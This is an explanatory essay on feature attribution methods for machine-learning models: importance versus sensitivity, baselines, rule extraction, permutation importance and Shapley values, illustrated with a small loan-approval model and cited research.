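# Feature Attribution: Feature Importance and Sensitivity Analysis as Ways to Explain Learned Systems

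## What does it mean to explain a learned system by its input features?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. Each method gives every input, such as an applicant's income, a pixel of a photograph or a word in a sentence, a score for its part in the output. In network security, for example, a detector may flag some traffic as an attack. If the highest scores fall on a large number of very short connections and a low rate of successful logins, an analyst can recognise a port scan and has a reason to trust the alarm (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022, *SoK*). The two most common methods, LIME and SHAP, have together been cited over 100,000 times, according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026).

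### The model as a function

A model can be treated as a function f that takes a list of input variables, called features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a number f(x), such as a price, a probability, or the score of one class among several. Training adjusts the internal parameters of f until its outputs fit a set of examples. After training, f stays fixed, and anyone with access to it can compute f(x) for any x.

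Computing f is much easier than understanding it. The simplest case is a linear model, y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + … + k_d x_d, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) describes how people read such a model: the sign of a coefficient gives the direction of a feature's influence, and its size gives the strength. But when two features are correlated, their coefficients don't adequately show what each contributes, and a feature measured in large units can dominate the others. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and nonlinear steps, so no single parameter corresponds to a feature such as income or a particular word, and printing the whole function would not help a reader understand it.

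Some researchers respond by building models that people can understand directly, such as small decision trees. Others train whichever model predicts best and explain it afterwards. These later explanations are called post hoc, and most feature attribution is of this kind. The approach is convenient, but Mumuni and Mumuni warn that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its prediction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that whether an explanation is post hoc or built into the model's design should not change how people use or test it.

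### A loan model

One small model serves as the example from here on. A lender's model has three features, each either 0 or 1: whether the applicant has a sufficient income, whether the applicant has savings, and whether the applicant has a guarantor, a person who promises to repay the loan if the applicant does not. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

f(income, savings, guarantor) = income AND (savings OR guarantor)

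In arithmetic, f = i · (s + g − s·g), where i, s and g are the three features. The applicant has all three, so x = (1,1,1) and f(x) = 1.

Some calculations need a population of applicants as well as this one. For those, we assume that all eight combinations of the three features are equally likely. The model approves (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) and refuses the other five, so the approval rate is 3/8. The function is simple enough to understand without an explanation method, so we can check any method's scores against it by hand.

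### Scores and baselines

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the attribution of a prediction F(x), relative to a baseline input x′, as a vector A_F(x, x′) = (a₁, …, a_n) in which a_i is the contribution of feature x_i. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) extends this to define an attribution method as any function that takes an input, a baseline and a model and returns n real numbers, one for each feature.

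That definition is so permissive that a procedure returning zero for every feature of every model would satisfy it. Judging one method better than another requires further conditions, which the field has specified less carefully. *RankingSHAP* (2024), a paper on explaining search and ranking systems, argues that researchers have seldom defined feature attribution rigorously, beyond requiring that the most important feature get the highest value.

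Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution needs a baseline because people blame an outcome on a cause by comparing that outcome, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. But a function cannot run with an input missing. The loan model needs a 0 or a 1 in every slot, so the baseline supplies values that stand for the absence of features. In image recognition, the baseline is usually an all-black image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices: a vector of zeros, the average input, an example drawn from the training data, or a reference designed for the type of data, such as a blurred copy of the image.

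The choice of baseline changes how much of the output the scores have to account for. Suppose the loan applicant's baseline is (0,0,0), a person without sufficient income, savings or a guarantor. The model's output there is 0, so the scores have to account for a rise from 0 to 1. If the baseline is instead the whole population of eight equally likely applicants, the average output is 3/8, and the scores have to account for only the remaining 5/8. Both comparisons are legitimate. In the loan model, 0 has a natural meaning because an applicant can have no guarantor. Features such as age or blood pressure have no value that naturally means absence, so someone has to choose one.

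Chen and colleagues therefore say that anyone proposing an attribution has to choose a baseline and define importance precisely. Sarpong and Commey go further, saying that every attribution method makes assumptions and that its scores mean little unless those assumptions are stated with them. Some methods need no baseline because they measure only how the output responds to small changes around x, but they still require a choice of how large a change to consider and in which direction.

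### One prediction or the whole model

A score can be local, describing one prediction, or global, describing the model's behaviour over a whole distribution of inputs. The applicant at (1,1,1) who wants to know why the lender approved her loan needs local scores, while an auditor who wants to know how much the lender's decisions depend on guarantors in general needs global ones.

A feature's importance for one prediction can differ from its importance to the model as a whole. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) illustrates this with a linear model that has a large coefficient on a feature whose values follow a bell curve. The feature matters a great deal across the data, but it contributes almost nothing for an individual whose value is near zero. If the coefficient is 10 and the person's value is 0.01, the feature adds 0.1 to the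 output, while another feature with a coefficient of 1 and a value of 2 adds 2. Ranking the two features by their contributions for this person would give the wrong order for the model as a whole.

### Contribution and change

Explaining an output by an input feature can mean describing the feature's importance or the output's sensitivity to it. Importance is how much the feature contributed to the output, compared with the case in which it was absent. Sensitivity is how the output would change if the feature's value changed.

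*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the coefficients, because a dollar in the first investment returns $1.05 and a dollar in the second returns $10. Someone who has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second may instead want to know where the final $115,000 came from. The first investment accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000 (the paper prints $1,000, evidently a slip). The ranking of the two features is now reversed, although the model and the features are the same.

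Courts have considered both concerns. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), arose after a mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight in her score, and an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm in this position must describe its procedure so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, and handing over the algorithm is not enough. It could also be appropriate to tell her how far a variation in those data would have led to a different result. Explaining how the firm used her data is close to a statement of importance,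 and explaining the effect of a variation is a statement of sensitivity. The press release does not require numerical scores for either.

### Loose terms

The field's vocabulary hides this difference. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) reports that authors use "attribution", "relevance", "importance", "contribution", "sensitivity" and "saliency" as synonyms. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) likewise treats saliency, relevance, importance and attribution as names for one task.

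Authors who distinguish importance from sensitivity do so in different ways. Rawal and colleagues class SHAP and LIME as forms of sensitivity analysis because both methods alter the inputs and record how the output changes. They contrast this with importance in the sense of predictiveness, which is how much knowing a feature's value helps someone predict the model's output. But SHAP alters inputs to compare a feature's presence with its absence, so its scores measure importance as defined above.

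The terms "local" and "global" are also ambiguous. Ancona and colleagues call a score global if it measures a feature's contribution relative to a baseline, and local if it measures the response to a tiny change, even though both scores concern a single input. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) follows this usage. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) does too, but cautions that other authors use the words differently.

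From here on, importance is how much a feature contributes to an output, or to a model's accuracy, compared with the feature being absent or uninformative. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the feature's value changes. Attribution covers any method that gives each feature a score, of either kind. Local and global refer only to scope, so the two distinctions cross:

| | Local: the applicant at (1,1,1) | Global: all eight kinds of applicant |
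|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much did the guarantor contribute to this approval? | How much does the guarantor feature contribute to the model's decisions overall? |
| Sensitivity | Would the decision change if this applicant lost the guarantor? | How often does a change in the guarantor feature change the decision? |

### Attribution, causal effect and explanation

Rawal and colleagues distinguish two settings in which people want explanations. In one, a model is already making decisions about people, and the aim is to explain those decisions. In the other, scientists train a model on data about a phenomenon, such as a disease, and explain the model hoping to learn about the phenomenon. Attribution scores describe f, so using them to learn about the world takes an additional step, which can fail even when the scores are correct.

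*Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows how a feature can receive a substantial score even though it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model will use age to correct the reading. Age then receives a substantial score. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

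Their simplest version of the problem has a target Y, an unrelated nuisance X₂, and a measurement X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model is f = X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly and gives both features a weight of 1. Suppose Y is 5 and X₂ is 2, so X₁ is 3 and the output is 5. If someone changes only the model's second input to 4, the output rises to 7. But if X₂ itself rises to 4 in the world, X₁ falls to 1 and the output stays at 5. The model gives X₂ as much weight as X₁, even though a real change in X₂ affects neither the output nor Y.

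Haufe and colleagues conclude that such cases put in doubt what it means for a model to "use" a feature at all. That seems too strong if the aim is only to describe f, since X₂ enters the formula with full weight and a score reflecting this is accurate. But their objection is decisive against reading the score as evidence about the target or as advice on what to change.

A feature's causal effect, by contrast, is what would follow from an outside intervention on that feature. According to Sarpong and Commey, most attribution methods do not measure causal effects, and their scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. Changing one entry of x and recomputing f intervenes only on the computation. In the world, a loan applicant who spends her savings on a course that leads to a better-paid job changes both her savings and her income. Whether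 she then repays the loan is also a separate question from whether the model approves it.

Explanation is the broadest of these terms. It includes scores, counterfactuals (descriptions of a nearby input that would have received a different output), similar cases from the data, and if-then rules such as the formula "income AND (savings OR guarantor)".

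## How does feature attribution differ from rule extraction?

Rule extraction restates a trained model as if-then rules. The loan model can be restated exactly in two rules. If an applicant has income and either savings or a guarantor, the lender approves the loan, and otherwise it refuses. The applicant can use these rules to work out the lender's decision for anyone, but they don't rank her income, savings and guarantor by importance. Three attribution scores for her own approval would rank them, but wouldn't let her work out other decisions.

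Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since 1988. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* lists 81 methods, 78 of which describe a whole network and 3 a single prediction. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) treats rule extraction and attribution as separate classes of explanation. In its scheme, extracted rules approximate how a network decides, whereas an attribution method changes an input or an internal part and records how much the change matters.

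### Reading rules from a network's units

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Decompositional methods extract rules from each unit separately and then combine them.

Suppose a single-unit network makes the loan decision. It gives income a weight of 2, gives savings and a guarantor a weight of 1 each, and approves when the total reaches 3. A subset algorithm, a widely used decompositional method, tries the inputs one at a time, then in pairs, then all together, to find sets that reach the threshold. No single input reaches it. Income and savings together reach 3, and so do income and a guarantor, but savings and a guarantor reach only 2. All three inputs reach 4, but the algorithm discards that set because it contains a smaller one that already works, which leaves the two exact rules.

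In larger networks, the method must also combine the rules for individual units. For example, a hidden unit might be active when there are savings or a guarantor, and the output unit might be active when there is income and the hidden unit is active. The method replaces the hidden unit in the output's rule with the conditions that activate it, so the rule becomes "income and (savings or a guarantor)".

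The search grows quickly, because n binary inputs form 2ⁿ possible sets. The loan model has 8 sets, and a unit with 30 inputs has more than a billion. To keep the search manageable, researchers limit the number of conditions in a rule, consider only combinations that occur in the data, or train the network so that fewer of its connections matter. Some use a more compact kind of rule, "at least m of these n conditions", which combines the loan rules into one that requires income and at least one of savings and a guarantor.

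Decompositional methods also assume that a hidden unit behaves like an on-off switch and stands for something meaningful. But according to the same survey, networks tend to spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. Most of the 81 methods were designed for shallow networks, with no more than three hidden layers.

Eclectic methods examine the network's internals but produce only rules that relate inputs to outputs. Validity-Interval Analysis, for example, takes a candidate rule, finds the range of signals the rule permits at each layer, and uses linear programming to check whether those ranges are consistent with the rule's conclusion.

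### Querying the model as a black box

Pedagogical methods train a simpler, readable model, called a surrogate, on the original model's outputs, without examining its internals. An early example, TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1995, grows a decision tree from a network's outputs and stops at a maximum size. This approach works with any model that can be queried, which makes it the most practical one for deep networks.

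For the loan model, the procedure first queries the model on all eight kinds of applicant, then chooses the tree's first split. Splitting on income puts four refusals on one side, and three approvals and one refusal on the other. Splitting on savings leaves approvals and refusals mixed on both sides, so the algorithm chooses income. It then splits the applicants with income by whether they have savings, and those of them without savings by whether they have a guarantor. The finished tree has three splits and agrees with the model on all eight kinds of applicant.

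Pruning the tree back to its first question leaves the rule "approve anyone with income". This rule differs from the model only on the applicant who has income and nothing else, so it gives the model's output on 7 of the 8 possible inputs. That share, 7/8, is its fidelity. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rule is right about who repays, so a surrogate that closely copies a bad model has high fidelity and low accuracy.

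The tree's second split could equally have been on the guarantor, since the model treats savings and a guarantor identically. A slightly different sample of applicants could have reversed their order. A feature's height in the tree therefore doesn't measure its importance.

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, address this instability in a method called Trustee. It works as follows:

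1. Label the training data with the model's outputs.
2. Draw a random sample, about 30% of the data, and grow a tree on part of it.
3. Test the tree on the rest of the sample. Add the inputs on which it disagrees with the model back into the data, so that later trees encounter them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune this tree to the k branches that classify the most inputs. The suggested starting value is k = 10.
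6. Repeat everything about ten times, and output the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity for classifiers by the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that the tree finds with how often the tree is right when it assigns that class. For models that output a number, they use R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the tree reproduces.

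They applied Trustee to seven published models, mostly classifiers of network traffic, and obtained fidelities between 0.99 and 1.00. Such fidelity can require a very large tree. The unpruned tree for a classifier that separates ordinary traffic from 13 kinds of attack had 899 nodes. But pruning sometimes loses little fidelity. For Kitsune, an anomaly detector that uses 115 statistics about traffic, a tree with three branches based on the number of packets in two time windows still had a fidelity of 0.94. The final repetition also helped, because without it a few of 50 trees for the attack classifier agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

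### When a faithful rule is wrong about the model

One of the seven models distinguishes traffic that passes through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic, using 784 bytes from each session. Trustee reproduced all the model's decisions on the test data with a decision tree that checked three bytes. These bytes had nothing to do with VPNs. The non-VPN samples contained an extra header that about 90% of the VPN samples lacked, so the same byte position held different kinds of information in the two classes.

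Jacobs and colleagues then altered those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble non-VPN traffic. According to the tree, the model should then have misclassified every VPN sample, but its average F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.398, which they compare to guessing, only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The model had many clues that pointed to the same answer, and the tree needed only a small group of them to match the model's outputs.

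The same thing can happen with the loan model. Suppose the lender's records contain only applicants who have both income and savings and applicants who have neither. The rule "approve anyone with savings" has a fidelity of 1 on those records, but its fidelity on all eight kinds of applicant is 5/8, no better than refusing everyone.

Another case is the classifier of 13 attacks, whose extracted tree identified Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory, by the size of the largest packet the server sent back. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with similar packet sizes but, unlike the original attackers, closed each connection promptly. The classifier missed all 1,000. The researchers present this as evidence against the classifier, and it is, but it also counts against the extracted rule, since by that rule the classifier should have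 caught the new attacks.

Rule extraction is still useful despite these failures. The rules led the investigators to faults in the data that a high test score had hidden, and the rules were specific enough for an experiment to refute. But a fidelity score holds only for inputs like the ones used to measure it.

### Rules for a single prediction

A local rule has to hold only for inputs similar to the one being explained, which is why Ras and colleagues consider local rules more faithful than global ones. The usual procedure is to generate variations of the input, query the model on them, fit a small decision tree to the results, and read the rule off the branch that contains the input. LORE, one of the three local methods in the survey, generates the variations with a genetic algorithm and also returns counterfactuals. Fitting a linear model instead of a tree gives a coefficient for each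 feature, which is how LIME produces its scores.

Anchors, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, the developers of LIME, introduced in 2018, searches for rules directly. It evaluates each candidate by two quantities. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that receive the same output as the original input. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. For the applicant at (1,1,1), with all eight kinds of applicant equally likely, some of the candidates are:

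| Conditions in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | 1 |
| Income | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Savings | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Savings and guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Income and savings | 1 | 1/4 |
| Income, savings and guarantor | 1 | 1/8 |

Anchors starts with no conditions and adds them until the precision is above a chosen level, such as 0.95, preferring rules with more coverage. Here it would stop at "income and savings" or the equally good "income and guarantor", because adding the third condition would halve the coverage without raising the precision. With a level of 0.7 it would stop at "income", which is shorter but fails for one in four of the applicants it covers.

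The search can't examine every possible input to a real model, so it estimates the rule's precision by sampling inputs that satisfy the rule. A rule is a sufficient reason if it is right for every possible input and no condition can be dropped from it. Finding one requires logical proof instead of sampling.

### What each kind of output leaves out

A rule gives the threshold at which a decision changes and the combination of conditions that produces the decision. Readers can also apply the rule to a new input and compare the result with the model's. Attribution scores provide none of this, even when they are correct.

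Three other lenders consider income, savings and a guarantor. The first requires all three, the second requires any two, and the third requires any one. Every lender's output is 0 for a baseline applicant with none of these and 1 for an applicant with all three. A method whose scores add up to this increase, and which gives interchangeable features equal scores, must give each feature 1/3 for every lender. The scores therefore cannot distinguish the lenders, even though only the third would approve an applicant with income alone. A rule extracted from each lender would show the difference.

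Rules have the opposite weakness in that they can become very long. If a lender looks at ten features and accepts anyone with at least five, the list of separate rules has 252 entries, one for every way of choosing five from ten. An attribution for the same decision has ten scores. The "at least m of n" form would shorten this list, but it helps less when features have many different weights. For an image classifier, a list of conditions on individual pixels would be unreadable, while a map of pixel scores at least shows where to look.

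Rules also don't rank features. Income appears in both loan rules, and savings and a guarantor appear in one each, but these counts don't establish a ranking because they ignore how many applicants each rule covers and how much would change if a condition were removed.

Ras and colleagues rate rules as the clearest kind of explanation because readers can interpret a short enough list of rules in only one way. Different readers can interpret the same map of attribution scores differently. Ras and colleagues also say that attribution methods identify which factors had a large effect without explaining why. This is true, but rules extracted by querying a model have much the same limitation, since they describe which inputs lead to which outputs and not the computation in between.

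### Decision trees for network controllers

Computer networking is a good field for comparing rules and scores, because its engineers already work with rules and need to fix what goes wrong. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2020) developed Metis, which converts a neural network that controls part of a computer network into a decision tree. They applied it to Pensieve, which chooses the quality of each few-second chunk of streaming video, and AuTO, which schedules traffic in data centres.

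A controller's decisions affect the situations it meets later, so a small error in the tree can lead to situations that the original controller would never have entered. Metis therefore lets the tree act, hands control back to the neural network when the tree strays, and adds the network's decisions there to the training data. It also gives more weight to situations in which a bad decision is costly. It samples a situation s in proportion to

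V(s) − min Q(s, a′),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onwards, Q(s, a′) is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a′, and the minimum is over all available actions. If every action leads to about the same reward, the difference is small and the tree can afford a mistake.

On recorded network traces and a testbed, the trees performed within 2% of the original controllers. Pruning Pensieve's tree from as many as 1,000 leaves to 200 reduced its performance by less than 0.6%. AuTO's decisions took 62 milliseconds on average, and its tree made them about 27 times faster. In a web browser, Pensieve added 9.36 seconds to a page's loading time, while its tree added 60 milliseconds. Similar performance doesn't establish fidelity, however, since two controllers can give viewers equally good video through different decisions.

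Meng and colleagues also used the tree for Pensieve to find improvements. The tree's first decisions depended on the quality of the previous piece of video, so they redesigned the neural network to feed this input directly into the output layer. This raised viewing quality in their tests by 5.1% on average. They also found that Pensieve almost never chose two of the middle quality levels. On a connection where one of these levels was always the best choice, Pensieve chose it 0.4% of the time and alternated between the levels above and below it. Adding examples of the missing levels to the tree's training data made the tree about 1% better than the original network on average.

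For systems that plan routes across a whole network, Meng and colleagues used scores. Each score is a weight between 0 and 1 for one link on one route, and Metis chooses the full set of weights, W, to minimise

D(Y_W, Y_I) + λ₁‖W‖ + λ₂H(W).

D measures how far the routing decisions move when the weights mask the inputs, ‖W‖ is the sum of the weights, and H(W) is an entropy term that is small when the weights are close to 0 or 1. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance these terms. A link keeps a high weight only if the decisions would change without it, so the weights measure importance. They also helped predict which alternative route would be faster if an operator had to move traffic off its chosen route. They were right in 72% of 750 comparisons, and another 19% were close to the dividing line.

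Patel, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations*, objected that trees of this kind are too hard to read. They ran Trustee on Gelato, a video controller used on Puffer, a research platform that streams live television. The tree had 195 decision nodes and a depth of 13, and after pruning it still had about 60 nodes and a depth of 10. When they asked why Gelato had picked a medium quality while the viewer's buffer of downloaded video was half full and shrinking, they got a path of conditions on buffer levels, piece sizes and upcoming qualities at various moments. These conditions were separate thresholds for what a human would describe as a trend.

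Patel and colleagues instead explain each decision through 16 concepts, such as "rapidly depleting buffer" and "volatile network throughput", which they obtained with the help of a language model. Their explainer matched Gelato's decisions 98% of the time, compared with 94% for Trustee. The comparison somewhat favors their explainer, because it uses Gelato's internal representation of each situation, while Trustee uses only inputs and outputs. Their explainer is also a form of attribution, because it combines the concepts in a weighted sum, with concepts in place of raw features. They make the same complaint about methods that score raw features, so they object more to using raw features as the units of explanation than to using rules.

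### Combining rules and scores

Some methods use scores to find rules. A causal index from 1990 multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. Its sign indicates whether the output tends to rise or fall with the input, and its size indicates how strongly, which gives rules such as "if x₂ is large, then the output is large". DEDEC, a later method, ranks the inputs by analysing the network's weights, then looks for rules among the highest-ranked ones. This shrinks the search but can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another.

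Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, go in the other direction and calculate importance from rules. Their method is meant for medical classifiers with hundreds of rules, where a doctor can read each rule but not see which features matter overall. It scores a rule k by its relevance,

q_k = covering × (1 − error),

where covering is the share of the rule's own class that satisfies it and error is the share of other cases that do. It then gives each feature i in the rule a relevance p_ki, based on how much the error rises when the conditions on that feature are deleted. The link between features i and j combines these over all rules:

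a_ij = 1 − ∏ₖ (1 − p_ki · p_kj · q_k).

After scaling all the links to add up to 100, a feature's importance is the sum of its links, including the link to itself.

In the loan example, each approval rule covers two of the three approved applicants and none of the refused ones, so its relevance is 2/3. Deleting income from the rule "income and savings" makes it cover two of the five refused applicants, and deleting savings makes it cover one. The formula gives income an importance of about 66, and savings and a guarantor about 17 each, which seems a reasonable ranking.

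The link between savings and a guarantor is 0, however, because no rule contains both. They still interact in the model, since either one makes the other unnecessary. The graph therefore shows which features work together within a rule but misses features that can replace each other. The scores also depend on how the rules are written. The decision tree grown earlier has the approval rules "income and savings" and "income, no savings, and a guarantor". These rules approve the same applicants, but the formula then scores savings well above the guarantor.

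Sirocchi and Verda report that on 15 public datasets their scores were competitive with existing importance measures and more robust. But when the rules come from a black-box model, the scores describe the rules, and they describe the model only as far as the rules are faithful to it.

### Is attribution the more basic of the two?

Attribution is arguably the foundation on which rules are built. Writing a rule requires knowing which features belong in it, and DEDEC makes identifying them an explicit first step. Tree-growing algorithms also compare features at every split. Attribution also remains possible for models with thousands of inputs, where a complete list of rules is infeasible.

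When a tree-growing algorithm compares features at a node, it measures how well each one separates the outputs of the cases there, not how much each contributes to a prediction. The resulting tree can rank two identical features differently. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* sorts methods into five approaches: attribution, searching for rules and testing them, fitting surrogates, optimising the inputs for a given class, and hybrids. Most of the methods it covers don't begin with attribution scores.

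A complete and exact set of rules determines the model's output for every input, so anyone who has it can calculate any attribution score that depends only on outputs. The scores do not determine the rules, since the three lenders use different rules but all receive scores of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Exact rules are rarely available for large models, though, and scores calculated from approximate rules inherit their errors. In practice both methods start by querying the model or examining its weights, and attribution is more basic only in the sense that it aims to recover less information about the model.

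## How is a feature's importance defined and computed?

To measure a feature's importance, a method has to simulate the feature's absence. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 existing methods work this way and that three choices determine each one:

1. How to remove a feature. A method can replace its value with zero, substitute values from other cases, blur part of an image, or train a new model without the feature.
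2. Which quantity to watch. This can be the output for one input, the error on one input, or the error over a whole dataset.
3. How to combine the effects of removing different sets of features. A method can remove one feature at a time, average over many sets, or search for a small set that is enough by itself.

| Method | Removal | Quantity watched | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Values from other cases | Error over a dataset | One feature at a time |
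| LOCO ("leave one covariate out") | Retraining without the feature | Error over a dataset | One feature at a time |
| Occlusion | Zeros | One output | One feature at a time |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other cases | One output | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Values that fit the remaining features | Error over a dataset | Shapley value |
| LIME for images | Default values | One output | Coefficients of an additive model |

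The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to build more than 60 new methods. They trace the underlying idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. It works as follows:

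1. Run the model on cases with known outcomes and record its average error.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the cases and leave the other features alone. The feature keeps its overall distribution but loses its connection to everything else.
3. Run the model on the altered data and record the error again.
4. Subtract the original error. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

In symbols, the importance of feature j is

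PI_j = E[ℓ(f(X₋ⱼ, X′ⱼ), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where E is an average over the data, ℓ is the error on one case, Y is the true outcome, X₋ⱼ is every feature except j, and X′ⱼ is a value of feature j from a random other case.

Suppose the lender's model is always right about who repays, so its error starts at 0. Shuffling income changes its value for half of the applicants. The change affects the decision only for the three-quarters who have savings or a guarantor, so the error rises to 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Shuffling savings also changes its value for half of the applicants, but this affects the decision only for the quarter who have an income and no guarantor, so the error rises to 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Shuffling the guarantor feature also raises the error to 1/8.

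These scores depend on the true outcomes as well as the model. Suppose instead that everyone with an income repays and nobody else does. The model now wrongly refuses applicants who have an income and nothing else, so its error is 1/8. Shuffling savings changes which applicants the model wrongly refuses but not how many, so savings scores 0, even though the model uses it. If we count changes in the model's own decisions instead of errors about repayment, savings scores 1/8 again. Both are reasonable measures of importance, but only the second measures how much the model relies on savings.

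### Why one feature at a time is not enough

For a single prediction, let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and the rest take their baseline values. For the applicant at (1,1,1) and the baseline (0,0,0), v is 1 for {income, savings}, {income, guarantor} and the set of all three features, and 0 for the other five sets.

Removing one feature at a time from the full set gives income a score of 1, but savings and the guarantor each score 0 because the applicant needs only one of them. If she lost both, the lender would refuse her. Adding one feature at a time to the baseline is no better, since all three features score 0 when no single one is enough for approval.

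A method therefore has to consider features together. One simple rule is to average v over all the sets that contain a feature. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) use this rule in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* to illustrate what can go wrong. In the loan example, the rule gives the features scores of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 7/4, although the output rose by only 1.

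### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among players whose contributions depend on who else takes part. To apply it to a model, we treat the features as the players and v as the proceeds. The features arrive one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in v when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival:

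φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_π [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over all n! orders π, and P is the set of features that arrive before i in that order. Many orders share the same P, so grouping them gives an equivalent formula over sets:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

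The loan model has six orders:

| Order of arrival | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, guarantor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Income, guarantor, savings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Savings, income, guarantor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings, guarantor, income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarantor, income, savings | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarantor, savings, income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these four conditions. The scores add up to the total change in v (completeness). Two features that always make the same contribution get equal scores (symmetry). A feature that never contributes gets 0 (dummy). If v is the sum of two functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two functions (additivity).

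Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized this approach in 2017 with SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". Methods called SHAP can use different v, and the choice of v affects the scores as much as Shapley's formula does.

### Why the baseline changes the numbers

Now suppose that absent features take values from the whole population of eight equally likely applicants, and let v(S) be the average output. With no features present, v is the approval rate, 3/8. With only income present, v is 3/4, because three of the four applicants with an income are approved. With savings, a guarantor or both present, but not income, v is 1/2. With income and at least one of the others present, v is 1.

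Income raises v by 3/8 in the two orders where it comes first and by 1/2 in the other four, so its Shapley value is (2 × 3/8 + 4 × 1/2)/6 = 11/24. Savings adds 1/8 in the two orders where it comes first, 1/4 in the order income, savings, guarantor, and 0 in the other three, so its average is 1/12. The guarantor also gets 1/12. The three scores add up to 5/8, as completeness requires.

The smaller total is only part of the difference. A background population is a mixture of individual baselines, and additivity makes each score the average of the scores for those baselines:

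| Baseline applicant | Output there | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has none of the three | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Has income only | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Has savings, a guarantor or both, but no income (three applicants) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Already approved (three applicants) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all eight | 3/8 | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

If we compare the applicant with someone who has only an income, her approval is due entirely to her savings and guarantor, because both people have an income. If we compare her with someone who has only savings, it is due entirely to her income. Each row is correct for its own comparison, but the average is not exactly right for any of them. The average also includes three comparisons with people who got the loan, so a lender that wants to tell her why she was approved when others were rejected should leave those three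 out.

### Sampling when there are too many features

An exact calculation needs v for every set of features. The loan model has 8 sets, but a model with 20 features has more than a million, and in general there are 2ⁿ. A random sample of orders gives a cheaper estimate:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a baseline input. If the baseline is a population, draw a random member of it.
2. Run the model on the baseline input.
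3. Change the features one at a time, in the chosen order, to their values in the input that needs explaining. Run the model after each change and credit the difference to the feature that just changed.
4. Repeat with new orders and baselines, and average each feature's credit.

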